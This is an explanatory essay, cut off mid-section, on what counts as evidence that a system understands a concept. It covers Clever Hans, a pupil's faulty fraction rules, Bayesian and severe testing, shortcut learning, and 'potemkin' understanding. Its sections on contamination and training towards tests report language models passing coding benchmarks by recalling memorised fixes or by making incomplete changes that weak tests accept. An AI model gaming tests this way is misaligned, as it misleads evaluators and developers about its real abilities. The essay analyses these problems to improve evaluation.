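# What counts as evidence that a system understands a concept, and why one test is not enough

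## What does it mean for a system to understand a concept?

To understand a concept is to grasp it well enough to use it beyond the cases one has memorised. Teachers look for understanding in pupils, and psychologists look for it in infants and animals. People have recently begun to argue about whether computer programs that write fluent prose have it. In each setting, the judge sees only a sample of behaviour, such as exam answers or an hour of talk, and has to infer from it what would happen in untested cases. Researchers disagree about how to do this, partly because they disagree about what understanding is.

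### Concepts and facts

A concept is a rule or category that applies to indefinitely many cases. "Haiku" covers every poem of a certain form, including those nobody has written yet. In economics, an allocation is "Pareto optimal" if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The term applies to the division of a cake as much as to a tax system. A fact, by contrast, is a single item, so someone who has memorized that Magellan died in the Philippines has the whole fact.

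The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) draws a related contrast between understanding and isolated knowledge. A person can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why it rains or what rain is. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen, and can anticipate whether and how a change in one part will affect the others. A list of facts about the engines she has already repaired would not be enough for her to do this.

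Philosophers also disagree about what sort of thing a concept is. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023) sets out the main positions. Most cognitive scientists treat concepts as mental representations, roughly word-like symbols that the mind combines into thoughts. Other theorists identify concepts with abilities, so having the concept "cat" might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. A third view takes concepts to be abstract objects, the meanings that words express. The description of a concept as a rule or category is compatible with all three views, but almost the same disagreement between representations and abilities arises over what understanding is.

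### Language models

Much of the current argument concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical weights, trained to predict text. During training, the network receives a stretch of writing and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. They usually then train the network to answer questions and follow instructions, for example by adjusting the weights towards answers that people rate highly. Many products also connect the network to outside tools such as web search. Since the training text includes much of what people have written about haiku and Pareto optimality, a correct answer about either does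 not by itself show how the network arrived at it.

### "S understands T"

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every claim about understanding can be stated precisely in the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is the target of understanding. People usually leave S and T vague. In "Do language models understand language?", S could be the whole class of such models, one particular trained model, that model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person coaching it. T could be the meanings of words or the grammar of English. Claims about people can be vague in the same way, since whether a student understands a piece of formal logic may depend on whether she has pencil and paper.

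The word "understand" also needs to be defined. Ability-based accounts define understanding by what a system can do, while model-based accounts define it by what the system has inside, such as a representation of how the parts of the thing being understood depend on one another. A theorist can combine the two, and can also add a requirement about the system's causal history or subjective experience.

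To show why the choice matters, Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a finite table of observed distances and returns the entry for the time in question. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For a fall of two seconds it returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so it is sometimes wrong about real objects, whereas a table of real measurements has the effect of the air built in. On the same assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

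Two fictional scientists agree on all of this but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is, and ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode thinks the score is an indirect sign of understanding, and ranks EQUATION higher because its formula captures how distance depends on time. Further marking of the answers won't settle this, because the scientists disagree about whether performance *constitutes* understanding or is only *evidence* of it.

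A fever is a raised body temperature. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, and it can be wrong if the thermometer is faulty. If a test score were understanding itself, a system with a higher score would understand more by definition, and the score could not be wrong. If the score is instead evidence of understanding, we can ask how good that evidence is, and a system with a higher score may understand less.

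In practice, even people who rely on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) mostly treat scores as evidence. Chen and colleagues point out that researchers who report a result on a reasoning benchmark want to say whether the system can reason in general, and care little about its grasp of those particular questions. This point lets the ability view avoid Dr Benchmark's ranking. Suppose the table in LOOK-UP covers only whole seconds, and somebody asks about a fall of 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres, but LOOK-UP has no entry to return. An ability theorist who cares about new cases can therefore rank EQUATION higher without looking inside either program.

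### Understanding as an ability

The ability view owes a good deal to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein recommended looking at what people do with a word, whereas earlier theories had looked for something in the world or the mind that gives the word its meaning. For a large class of cases, he wrote, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*). Later philosophers extended this idea to understanding. On their view, a person understands "bottle" if she can use the word appropriately in different contexts.

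In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a teacher asks a pupil to continue the series "+2" beyond 1000, and the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When corrected, he protests that he went on in the same way. His answers up to 1000 may have matched the teacher's, so a finite run of correct test answers is compatible with more than one rule. Even if the pupil had the right rule in his head, he would still have to apply it, and could apply it wrongly. Michael Dummett, whom Margolis and Laurence quote, later made a similar argument against mental representations in general. If an image comes to mind when someone uses a word, we still have to ask what makes it an image of that concept. Commentators dispute what Wittgenstein concluded about rules, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in the passages that follow the idea that meaningful language needs public standards, by which other people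 could in principle judge whether a use is correct.

In *What Is Understanding?*, Perkins reaches a similar position using classroom examples. He calls knowledge "information on tap", which a student can reproduce when asked. Understanding is a "flexible performance capability", which a student shows by explaining, extrapolating or applying what she knows in ways that go beyond routine. Before introducing the classification of plants and animals, one teacher he describes asked her students to survey a junk drawer at home and invent a classification for its contents. The exercise was informative because it was new to the students. If they had already sorted five drawers, the teacher would have learned little from a sixth. Perkins also mentions a physics question without numbers: if an object falls from an aeroplane, and we neglect air friction, does it land ahead of the plane, directly under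 it or behind it? A student can't answer this just by plugging numbers into a formula.

Perkins goes beyond how we recognise understanding and claims that the flexible capability *is* the understanding. A student who pictures electric current as a fluid moving through the wires has a mental model, but she must still work out what happens to the fluid at a resistor and what that means for the circuit. If a defender of mental models answers that having the model includes being able to work with it, Perkins takes this as conceding that understanding lies in the capability. Conversely, native speakers produce, judge and correct sentences flexibly without any access to the rules of their grammar. Perkins argues that proposing a hidden structure that guides them adds little to saying they have the capability.

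The first half of this argument is hard to deny: an inner model without the skill to use it falls short of understanding. The second half is weaker, because hidden structure may add something. Two systems can agree on every case anyone has tried and differ on the next one, and their structure explains where they will differ.

### Objections to each account

The main difficulty for ability-based accounts is that nobody observes an ability directly. If EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum well, it may understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests narrow the possibilities, but saying that a system has an ability always claims more than its recorded behaviour shows. According to Chen and colleagues, this is one reason researchers look inside systems.

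Psychologists distinguish *performance*, what a system does on a given occasion, from *competence*, the ability it has. Performance can understate competence. In an example from Perkins, someone with a good mental map of her neighbourhood gives a visitor misleading directions because she momentarily forgets a turn that she would never miss herself. Performance can also overstate competence. If a test asked only about times in LOOK-UP's table, LOOK-UP would seem able to predict any fall. Ability theorists need this distinction as much as their opponents do, because they identify understanding with a competence but can observe only performance.

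Model-based accounts have to specify which internal properties amount to understanding, and researchers then have to find out whether a system has them. They often infer internal structure from patterns of performance or from correlations, so the evidence is again indirect, and the methods can be unreliable. A system might also have the relevant structure without using it. If research showed that a man's brain encodes information corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation, but he commonly misapplied the law, we might well be reluctant to say that he understands it. A plausible model-based account therefore has to require that the structure guides behaviour, which makes abilities part of the account again. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the two families of accounts, which differ in principle, converge in practice.

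The added requirements raise a different problem for judging understanding by behaviour. Imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient, Alex, through many conversations. It has never met another woman, Alex B., who is so similar that talking to her would have left it in exactly the same state. If we say the system understands Alex but not Alex B., we are relying on its history, which its present behaviour does not reveal. Experience raises a similar problem. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even if she uses the word correctly.

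Feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports psychological work showing that people who think they know how a bicycle's pedals drive it forward are often quite wrong. John Searle's Chinese Room and Ned Block's look-up machine are well-known thought experiments about whether a system could behave entirely correctly and still understand nothing.

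### Degrees of understanding

Understanding is rarely all or nothing. *Explicating objectual understanding*, a philosophical paper on understanding whole subject matters, proposes that a person understands a subject only if she is sufficiently committed to some theory of it. How well she understands it then depends on how well she can use the theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified her commitment is. She can do well on one of these and poorly on another, as when a student uses an outdated theory with great skill.

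The families of accounts differ on what makes understanding deeper. On a model-based view, someone who knows Newton's laws of motion understands the planets more deeply than someone who knows only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's laws follow from more basic principles. On an ability-based view, deeper understanding means better or broader performance.

Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, turn the ability version into a five-level scale for understanding an algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's method, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainders.

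| Level | What the system must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get simple cases right | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2 | Show the steps | Do the same for 462 and 948, with each step |
| 3 | State the procedure in general | Write a program that works for any two integers |
| 4 | Produce a case with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that, paired with 55, needs the most steps |
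| 5 | Reason about changes to the input or the method | Does doubling the larger number always add divisions? |

Reid and Vempala call the first three levels shallow because a hard-coded script could reach all of them. The later questions require some idea of why the method behaves as it does. The answer at level 4 is 34, the neighbour of 55 in the Fibonacci sequence. The answer at level 5 is no, because 3 and 2 take two divisions while 6 and 2 take one. The levels are meant to rise in difficulty, but they do not formally follow from one another, so passing level 4 does not guarantee passing level 2.

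*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shallow from deep understanding differently, for the case of language. It defines shallow understanding as a representation of a sentence built only from knowledge of how people use words. This is already a considerable achievement, because such a representation carries over between paraphrases and even between languages. Deep understanding involves building a mental model of the people, objects and places that the sentence describes. In one of the paper's examples, a man transfers wet glue from one piece of wood to another. A shallow reader works out who moves what and where to, while a deep reader may also wonder whether he scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together.

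Casto and colleagues base their case on brain imaging. The brain's language areas respond about as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to an ordinary sentence about walking a dog, which suggests that these areas do not check whether a sentence is plausible. From this they infer that deep understanding requires passing information on to other regions. They admit that there is strong evidence of this for very few brain systems, most clearly the one that deals with other people's thoughts. Their clearest example of a machine with only shallow understanding is GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and they do not extend that verdict to current models. They also acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to measure the depth of language understanding from behaviour.

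Reid and Vempala thus use "shallow" differently from Casto and colleagues. A program that runs Euclid's method flawlessly is shallow on Reid and Vempala's scale, while the scale used by Casto and colleagues does not cover such a program.

### Three behavioural criteria

Anyone judging from the outside whether a system understands a concept has to rely on its behaviour. Three behaviours seem somewhat plausible as evidence at first: using the concept consistently across contexts, discussing it successfully with knowledgeable people, and drawing apt analogies.

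The case for consistent use is that a concept applies to indefinitely many cases, as "haiku" does to poems. A person who has the concept should be able to recognise a haiku, write one and repair a faulty one, whether asked in an examination or over dinner. The mechanic with the unfamiliar engine meets this standard, but LOOK-UP fails it at 2.5 seconds.

In conversation, people who know the subject can apply the public standards of correctness that Wittgenstein's account requires. They can tell correct use of a concept from merely fluent use. They can also base each question on the last answer, which makes it harder to rely on prepared material. Perkins compares learning for understanding to learning to improvise jazz or hold a good conversation.

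Analogies are promising evidence of understanding because a good one preserves the relations between the parts of a thing while almost everything else changes. If understanding is largely seeing how things connect, someone who understands a thing should be able to find the same pattern in another setting. Perkins notes that students who can explain the forces behind the Boston Tea Party in their own words may still have trouble relating it to more recent social protests. Reid and Vempala also expect a level 4 explanation to use examples and analogies that suit its audience.

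A system may not have to satisfy all three. EQUATION can't converse or draw analogies, so anyone who agrees with Dr Decode that it has some understanding of falling objects must accept that neither ability is necessary.

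## Why is one passed test weak evidence?

A system can pass a test of consistent use, conversation or analogy for reasons that have little to do with understanding the concept. A pass is evidence of understanding only to the extent that a system without that understanding would probably have failed. The cases of a horse and a schoolboy show that other explanations for a pass can go unnoticed for a long time when nobody designs a test to expose them.

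### Clever Hans

In 1904 a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, Mr von Osten, owned a horse named Hans that seemed able to calculate. Hans tapped with his right forefoot to do sums, spell words, name musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. Von Osten had taught him much as he would have taught a child, using wooden pins and a counting frame, and rewarded him with bread and carrots.

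That September thirteen men examined the horse, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, but nobody saw a signal. Hans had also answered strangers correctly while von Osten was away, which made deliberate fraud unlikely. The group reported that it had found no tricks and believed it had also ruled out unintentional signals of the familiar kinds. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think.

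Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* records the experiments that followed in October and November. Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. In the addition trials, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the total.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
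|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans evidently got the answers from the people around him, and tests with large blinders showed that he got them by sight. He was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

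Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, their heads jerked up a little and Hans stopped. Pfungst could then get any answer he liked. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst later took the horse's place in the laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn thought of numbers. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, which was usually smaller than a millimetre.

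The signal also explained the mistakes that made Hans seem most like a child counting. He was sometimes off by one, and sometimes seemed to hesitate over the last tap. Pfungst could produce both effects by moving his head slightly too early or too late.

Before these experiments, Hans had passed many tests, on several subjects and with several questioners. In almost all of them, he could see someone who knew the answer. A horse that could count and a horse that watched people's heads for cues would both have done well under those conditions, so a thousand more successes of the same kind would not have shown which one Hans was.

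### Benny

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old whose teacher thought him one of her best mathematics pupils. His school used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which children worked alone through exercises and tests at their own speed. An aide marked the work against an answer key, and a pupil who scored at least 80% could move on. Benny had used the programme since second grade and had completed more units than most of his class.

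Erlwanger talked to Benny and found that he had his own rules. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and then decided where to put the point, so 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. This method gave 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, which did not trouble him. To add decimals, he added the digits as whole numbers and gave the answer as many decimal places as the two numbers had in total, so .3 + .4 became .07.

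Benny placed the decimal point the same way when he multiplied, and the rule is correct for multiplication (.2 × .3 × .4 = .024). A page of multiplication exercises therefore could not distinguish him from a pupil who knew why the rule worked, but one addition problem could.

The marking made things worse. When Benny scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. The key gave only one form of each answer, so the aide would mark 2/4 wrong if the key had 1/2. Benny correctly saw that these are the same number, but he then concluded that his other rejected answers were also equivalent to the ones in the key. He agreed with Erlwanger that finding the answer in the key was a game, "like a wild goose chase".

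Erlwanger gave Benny remedial lessons twice a week for eight weeks. Five weeks later, Benny correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08. But he still wrote .3 + .4 as .07. He gave 3/10 + 4/10 as .7, and thought both answers were right because only one of the questions had decimals in it.

The study shows that a pupil could have years of passing marks and still seriously misunderstand the material. It covers only Benny, so we can't infer from it how common such pupils were, and it doesn't match each of his passing marks to the rule that produced it. Unlike Hans, whose tapping had nothing to do with arithmetic, Benny was working with the numbers and seemed to understand halves and quarters. The alternative to "he understands fractions" was that he passed through a mixture of sound knowledge, rules that happened to work, and answers fitted to the key.

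### How much a pass should change our minds

Suppose a system either understands a concept or relies on a particular shortcut, a way of getting the answers right that does not depend on the concept. Before the test, we think these are equally likely. A system that understands the concept will pass with probability 0.95, since it can still make mistakes. A system that uses the shortcut will pass with probability 0.70.

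The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second:

0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.36

To update on the pass, we multiply our starting odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 (a probability of 50%) become 1.36 to 1 (a probability of 1.36/2.36, or 58%).

Suppose the system also passes two near-copies of the test, such as the same exercises with different numbers. If the shortcut works on one version, it works on all three, so a system that uses it still has a 0.70 chance of passing the whole set. If a system with understanding also passes all three or none, the ratio is still 1.36 and the probability still 58% after three passes.

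Now suppose a system takes three independent tests, and the shortcut works only 20% of the time on each. Independent here means that once we know whether the system understands or uses the shortcut, its result on one test doesn't help predict its result on the next. A system that understands passes all three with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, while a system that uses the shortcut does so with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. The first probability is about 107 times the second, which raises the probability of understanding to 99%.

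The improvement has two sources, which the following table separates.

| Tests passed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One test that the shortcut passes 70% of the time | 1.36 | 58% |
| Three near-copies of that test | 1.36 | 58% |
| Three independent tests, 70% each | 2.5 | 71% |
| One test that the shortcut passes 20% of the time | 4.75 | 83% |
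| Three independent tests, 20% each | 107 | 99% |

Passing one test that a system relying on a shortcut would usually fail is better evidence of understanding than passing three independent tests that it would usually pass. Whether a single pass is weak evidence therefore depends on how easily a system could pass without understanding the concept, which is often hard to know in advance.

The starting probability matters too. Someone who began at 10% would be at only 13% after the first test in the table, but at 92% after the three hard ones. With strong enough evidence, people who start with very different probabilities end up with fairly similar ones.

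The assumption that there are only two possibilities is harder to defend. Suppose we reserve 5% for some rival that nobody has thought of and that passes as often as real understanding does, leaving 45% for the known shortcut. Three hard tests now raise the probability of understanding to 90% instead of 99%, and no number of further tests of this kind will raise it past 91%. The men who examined Hans in September missed a rival they hadn't thought of. They looked for the signals that trainers were known to use, but Hans was responding to a different one. The look-up machine mentioned earlier was invented to raise a further problem, which is whether any finite set of tests could rule out every such rival.

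### Severe testing

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, bases a general account of evidence on a similar idea. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo holds that a claim is severely tested to the extent that it passes a test that "probably would have found flaws, were they present". *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* restates Mayo and Spanos's more formal definition, which requires that the data agree with the hypothesis and that the test had a very high probability of giving a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

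A passing mark satisfies only the first part. To check the second, we have to ask how a system without understanding would have done. In the example above, a system using the shortcut would have failed the first test only 30% of the time, but at least one of the three hard tests 99.2% of the time. According to *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), a post on Mayo's blog Error Statistics, a claim can "pass" a test even if little has been done to rule out the ways it could be false, but such a pass is no evidence for the claim.

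Mayo would object to the percentages in the table, because she distinguishes a well-tested claim from a probable one. Suppose we are already 90% sure that a professor of mathematics understands fractions, and we watch her pass the easy test. We are now about 92% sure, but nearly all of that confidence comes from what we knew about her before, so the claim is probable but has barely been tested. Reporting the likelihood ratio as well as the final percentage shows how little the test added.

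Severity also depends on how people choose which results to report. Mayo (2025) points to data dredging, multiple testing and cherry picking as practices that often lead to mistaken conclusions, in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*. Suppose a developer gives a system ten independent tests, each of which the shortcut passes 20% of the time, and announces that the system has passed one. A reader who hears only about that test will raise their confidence that the system understands from 50% to 83%. But a system using the shortcut had an 89% chance of passing at least one of the ten tests, so if we know only that the system passed at least one, our confidence should rise only to about 53%.

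Statisticians disagree about whether results that could have occurred, but did not, should affect the weight of the results that did. Both sides can reach the same conclusion in this example if Bayesians, who measure evidence by likelihood ratios, take into account that the developer picked the test after seeing the results.

### Does varied evidence help?

If near-copies add so little, it seems natural to recommend variety. According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, a more diverse body of evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal (Claveau and Grenier, 2017, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*). Some philosophers believed they had proved this formally, until Bovens and Hartmann produced counterexamples in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002).

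In their model, an instrument reports whether a prediction of some hypothesis holds. A reliable instrument always reports the truth. An unreliable one is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability whatever the truth is. We don't know which kind we have. Suppose we receive two positive reports about the same prediction. Write r for the probability that an instrument is reliable, and a for the probability that a randomiser gives a positive report. Two reports from separate instruments confirm the hypothesis more than two from a single instrument only if

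2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1

In the simplest case, the hypothesis is the prediction itself and starts at a probability of 50%. If r and a are both 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.5 and separate instruments are better. Two positive reports from separate instruments raise the probability to 90%, compared with 83% if both come from a single instrument. If r and a are both 0.2, the left-hand side is 1.28 and the single instrument is better, by 88% to 84%. A randomiser that gives a positive report only a fifth of the time is unlikely to give two in a row, so two positive reports from the same instrument suggest that it is reliable.

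In Bovens and Hartmann's other counterexample, a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different prediction of the same hypothesis, can lower our confidence in that hypothesis. Suppose each prediction holds 30% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The instrument has an even chance of being reliable, and if it is unreliable it gives a positive report at random 90% of the time. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 56%, and a second lowers it to 53%. Both predictions were unlikely to hold, so two positive reports make us suspect that the instrument reports "yes" to everything, much as we would suspect an examiner who passed every candidate. The probability that the instrument is reliable falls from 50% to 16% after the first report and to 5% after the second. In their model, this cannot happen if the second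 report comes from an independent instrument.

These results depend on treating an unreliable source as a randomiser, but a shortcut tends to be systematic. Benny's rule for decimals gave the right answer to every multiplication and the wrong answer to .3 + .4 each time Erlwanger asked. Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, models unreliable sources as systematically biased and finds that the thesis holds again when fully independent sources are compared with fully dependent ones. Some exceptions return once he allows degrees of independence. Claveau and Grenier later found more, including cases that arise however likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information in either Claveau's model or Bovens and Hartmann's,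 while real instruments are often only partly biased.

Testing a system on different subjects adds little evidence of understanding if the same trick works on all of them. Hans could answer questions on music, spelling and arithmetic by watching a person's head. Pfungst's two kinds of trial used the same horse and the same cards, and differed only in whether the questioner knew the number. That small difference was informative because it separated the rival explanations.

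### Shortcuts

As with Hans, we have to ask what besides understanding could explain a language model's passing a test. The model may, for example, have learned some feature of the questions that usually goes with the right answer.

The best-known demonstration is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen. They studied programs trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, which did well on the standard benchmark. They suspected that the programs were answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first, a rule that usually gave the right answer on that benchmark. So they wrote a set of pairs, called HANS, for which this rule gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". On most of these pairs, the programs did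 far worse than random guessing.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) collects similar cases from across the field and defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In one example, a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse on images from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal marker in the image, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others.

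These systems are old, and we can infer little about the models of 2026 from their particular failures, but some recent tests can still be passed by a shortcut. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-bench Pro, a recent benchmark in which a model has to make a requested change to real software and automatic tests check the result. For some tasks, the tests covered too little of the request, so an incomplete change could pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review done largely by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. The audit does not establish how many passes were for incomplete changes, but it does mean that a model can pass the tests without making the full change. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

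### Contamination

A model's training data may also have included the test's questions or answers, which is called contamination. The model can then pass by recalling answers, much as the LOOK-UP program returned recorded distances without calculating anything.

A recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a public software project. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests that will check it. Since the projects are public, the original fix may well be in the training data.

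OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for whether models had memorized the benchmark's tasks. Researchers used GPT-5 to prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out what each had memorized about a task. For certain tasks, each model could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the problem and its repair when the prompt contained little more than the task's reference number.

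This shows that all three models had seen some of the problems, but not how many points each of them owed to having seen them. OpenAI also reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had met in training. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and judged that 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had serious flaws, such as tests that required a detail the description never mentioned. A programmer working only from the descriptions should have great trouble with these problems, which makes the effect of having seen them in training easier to detect.

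GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not require. The model's written reasoning included a note that this parameter might have been added in about version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. On a task like this, a pass is more probable if the model has seen the solution, or notes about it, than if it is simply good at programming. The likelihood ratio of skill to prior exposure is therefore below 1, so a pass is evidence against skill, the explanation the benchmark was meant to support.

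Contamination is sometimes hard to separate from legitimate knowledge. An experienced programmer might also remember what changed in version 4.1, and we would normally give her credit for that. But success that relies on this memory doesn't show that she could repair a program she had never read about.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. After a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, so it withdrew the recommendation. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels the older benchmark "Flawed". This outside judgment is useful because OpenAI competes with other companies on the tests it is judging.

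### Training towards the test

Even a test that no model has seen can lose its value if developers tune their models to score well on it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials rely on them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

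The earlier calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose systems that lack the concept pass a new benchmark only 20% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a system has the concept from 50% to 83%. Developers start to announce their scores, and each wants a better one. Without copying the questions, they can train on thousands of similar exercises, or build several versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score. If systems without the concept now pass 70% of the time, a pass raises the probability from 50% to only 58%, although the questions have not changed.

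This can happen without anyone cheating. Von Osten believed in his horse and seems to have been astonished when it failed while wearing blinders. But he rewarded Hans for the right number of taps, however Hans arrived at it, and Stumpf concluded that these rewards had taught the horse to attend more closely to von Osten's posture. Erlwanger similarly criticises Benny's programme for rewarding correct answers regardless of how pupils got them. Developers run the same risk when they train a language model by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, because answers reached by an unsound method can pass too.

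Training towards a test can produce understanding. Pupils who practise on old examination papers often learn the subject, and a model trained on thousands of programming exercises may become better at programming. But a score can also rise because the model has memorised answers or learned a shortcut that works on that type of question. To find out which has happened, we need a test that the developers were not training the model to pass. A new question of the same type rules out a memorised answer, but the model could still use a shortcut to solve it.

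Passing a test is also weaker evidence when the test was designed to catch someone else's mistakes. A teacher who has met pupils like Benny knows to ask for .3 + .4, and the answer will usually reveal a wrong rule. Keystone sets, small groups of questions that only someone who understands the concept would answer correctly, rely on this knowledge of the mistakes people make. A language model has read far more than any pupil and may go wrong in ways that no teacher has seen, so it may misunderstand the concept and still easily answer a question that would expose a child's confusion.

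## Does stating a definition show that a system can use the concept?

Language models give excellent definitions, but these are a poor guide to what the models can do with the concepts. With people, asking for a definition is a quick way to check understanding, because we usually expect a person who can explain what a haiku is to recognise one as well. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of why a model might define a concept well but be unable to use it, and reports how often this happened in tests of seven models.

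### Why exams work for people

An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, a few questions are enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake with every poem, so one poem can reveal it.

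To make this precise, let X be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as poems that might be haiku and sentences that might define the word. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each item in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, written f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have, which contains f* and the usual misunderstandings. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of items for which the following holds:

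if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, anyone who gets all the items in S right must have the correct interpretation, because no human misunderstanding fits those answers.

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only two ways, the correct one and the 5-8-5 one. The table adds a third interpretation, used by an imaginary machine.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-9-4 poem |
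|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Haiku | Not a haiku | Not a haiku |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |

For people, the first poem is a keystone set by itself, since only those who interpret the concept correctly will accept it. The machine also accepts it and rejects the 5-8-5 poem, but gets the third wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call a wrong answer from a system that has passed the keystone set a *potemkin*, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend. If teachers found that pupils also made the 17-syllable mistake, they would add a 4-9-4 poem to the exam.

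Let M be the set of interpretations that language models might have. If M is the same as H, an exam that is valid for people is also valid for models. Mancoridis and colleagues also claim the converse, that the exam is valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This is slightly too strong, because the exam is valid as long as no model with a wrong interpretation can pass it. A model that expected lines of 6, 7 and 5 syllables might be making a mistake no person makes, but it would reject the 5-7-5 poem and fail. However, if models make unfamiliar mistakes, we have no reason to expect that every model with a wrong interpretation will fail, because nobody chose the questions with those mistakes in mind.

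A high score still predicts success on more questions of the same kind. A model that correctly answers 95% of a random sample of exam questions should do about as well on another random sample. But potemkins undermine the inference from answering exam questions to doing the other things we expect of someone who has the concept.

### From definitions to use

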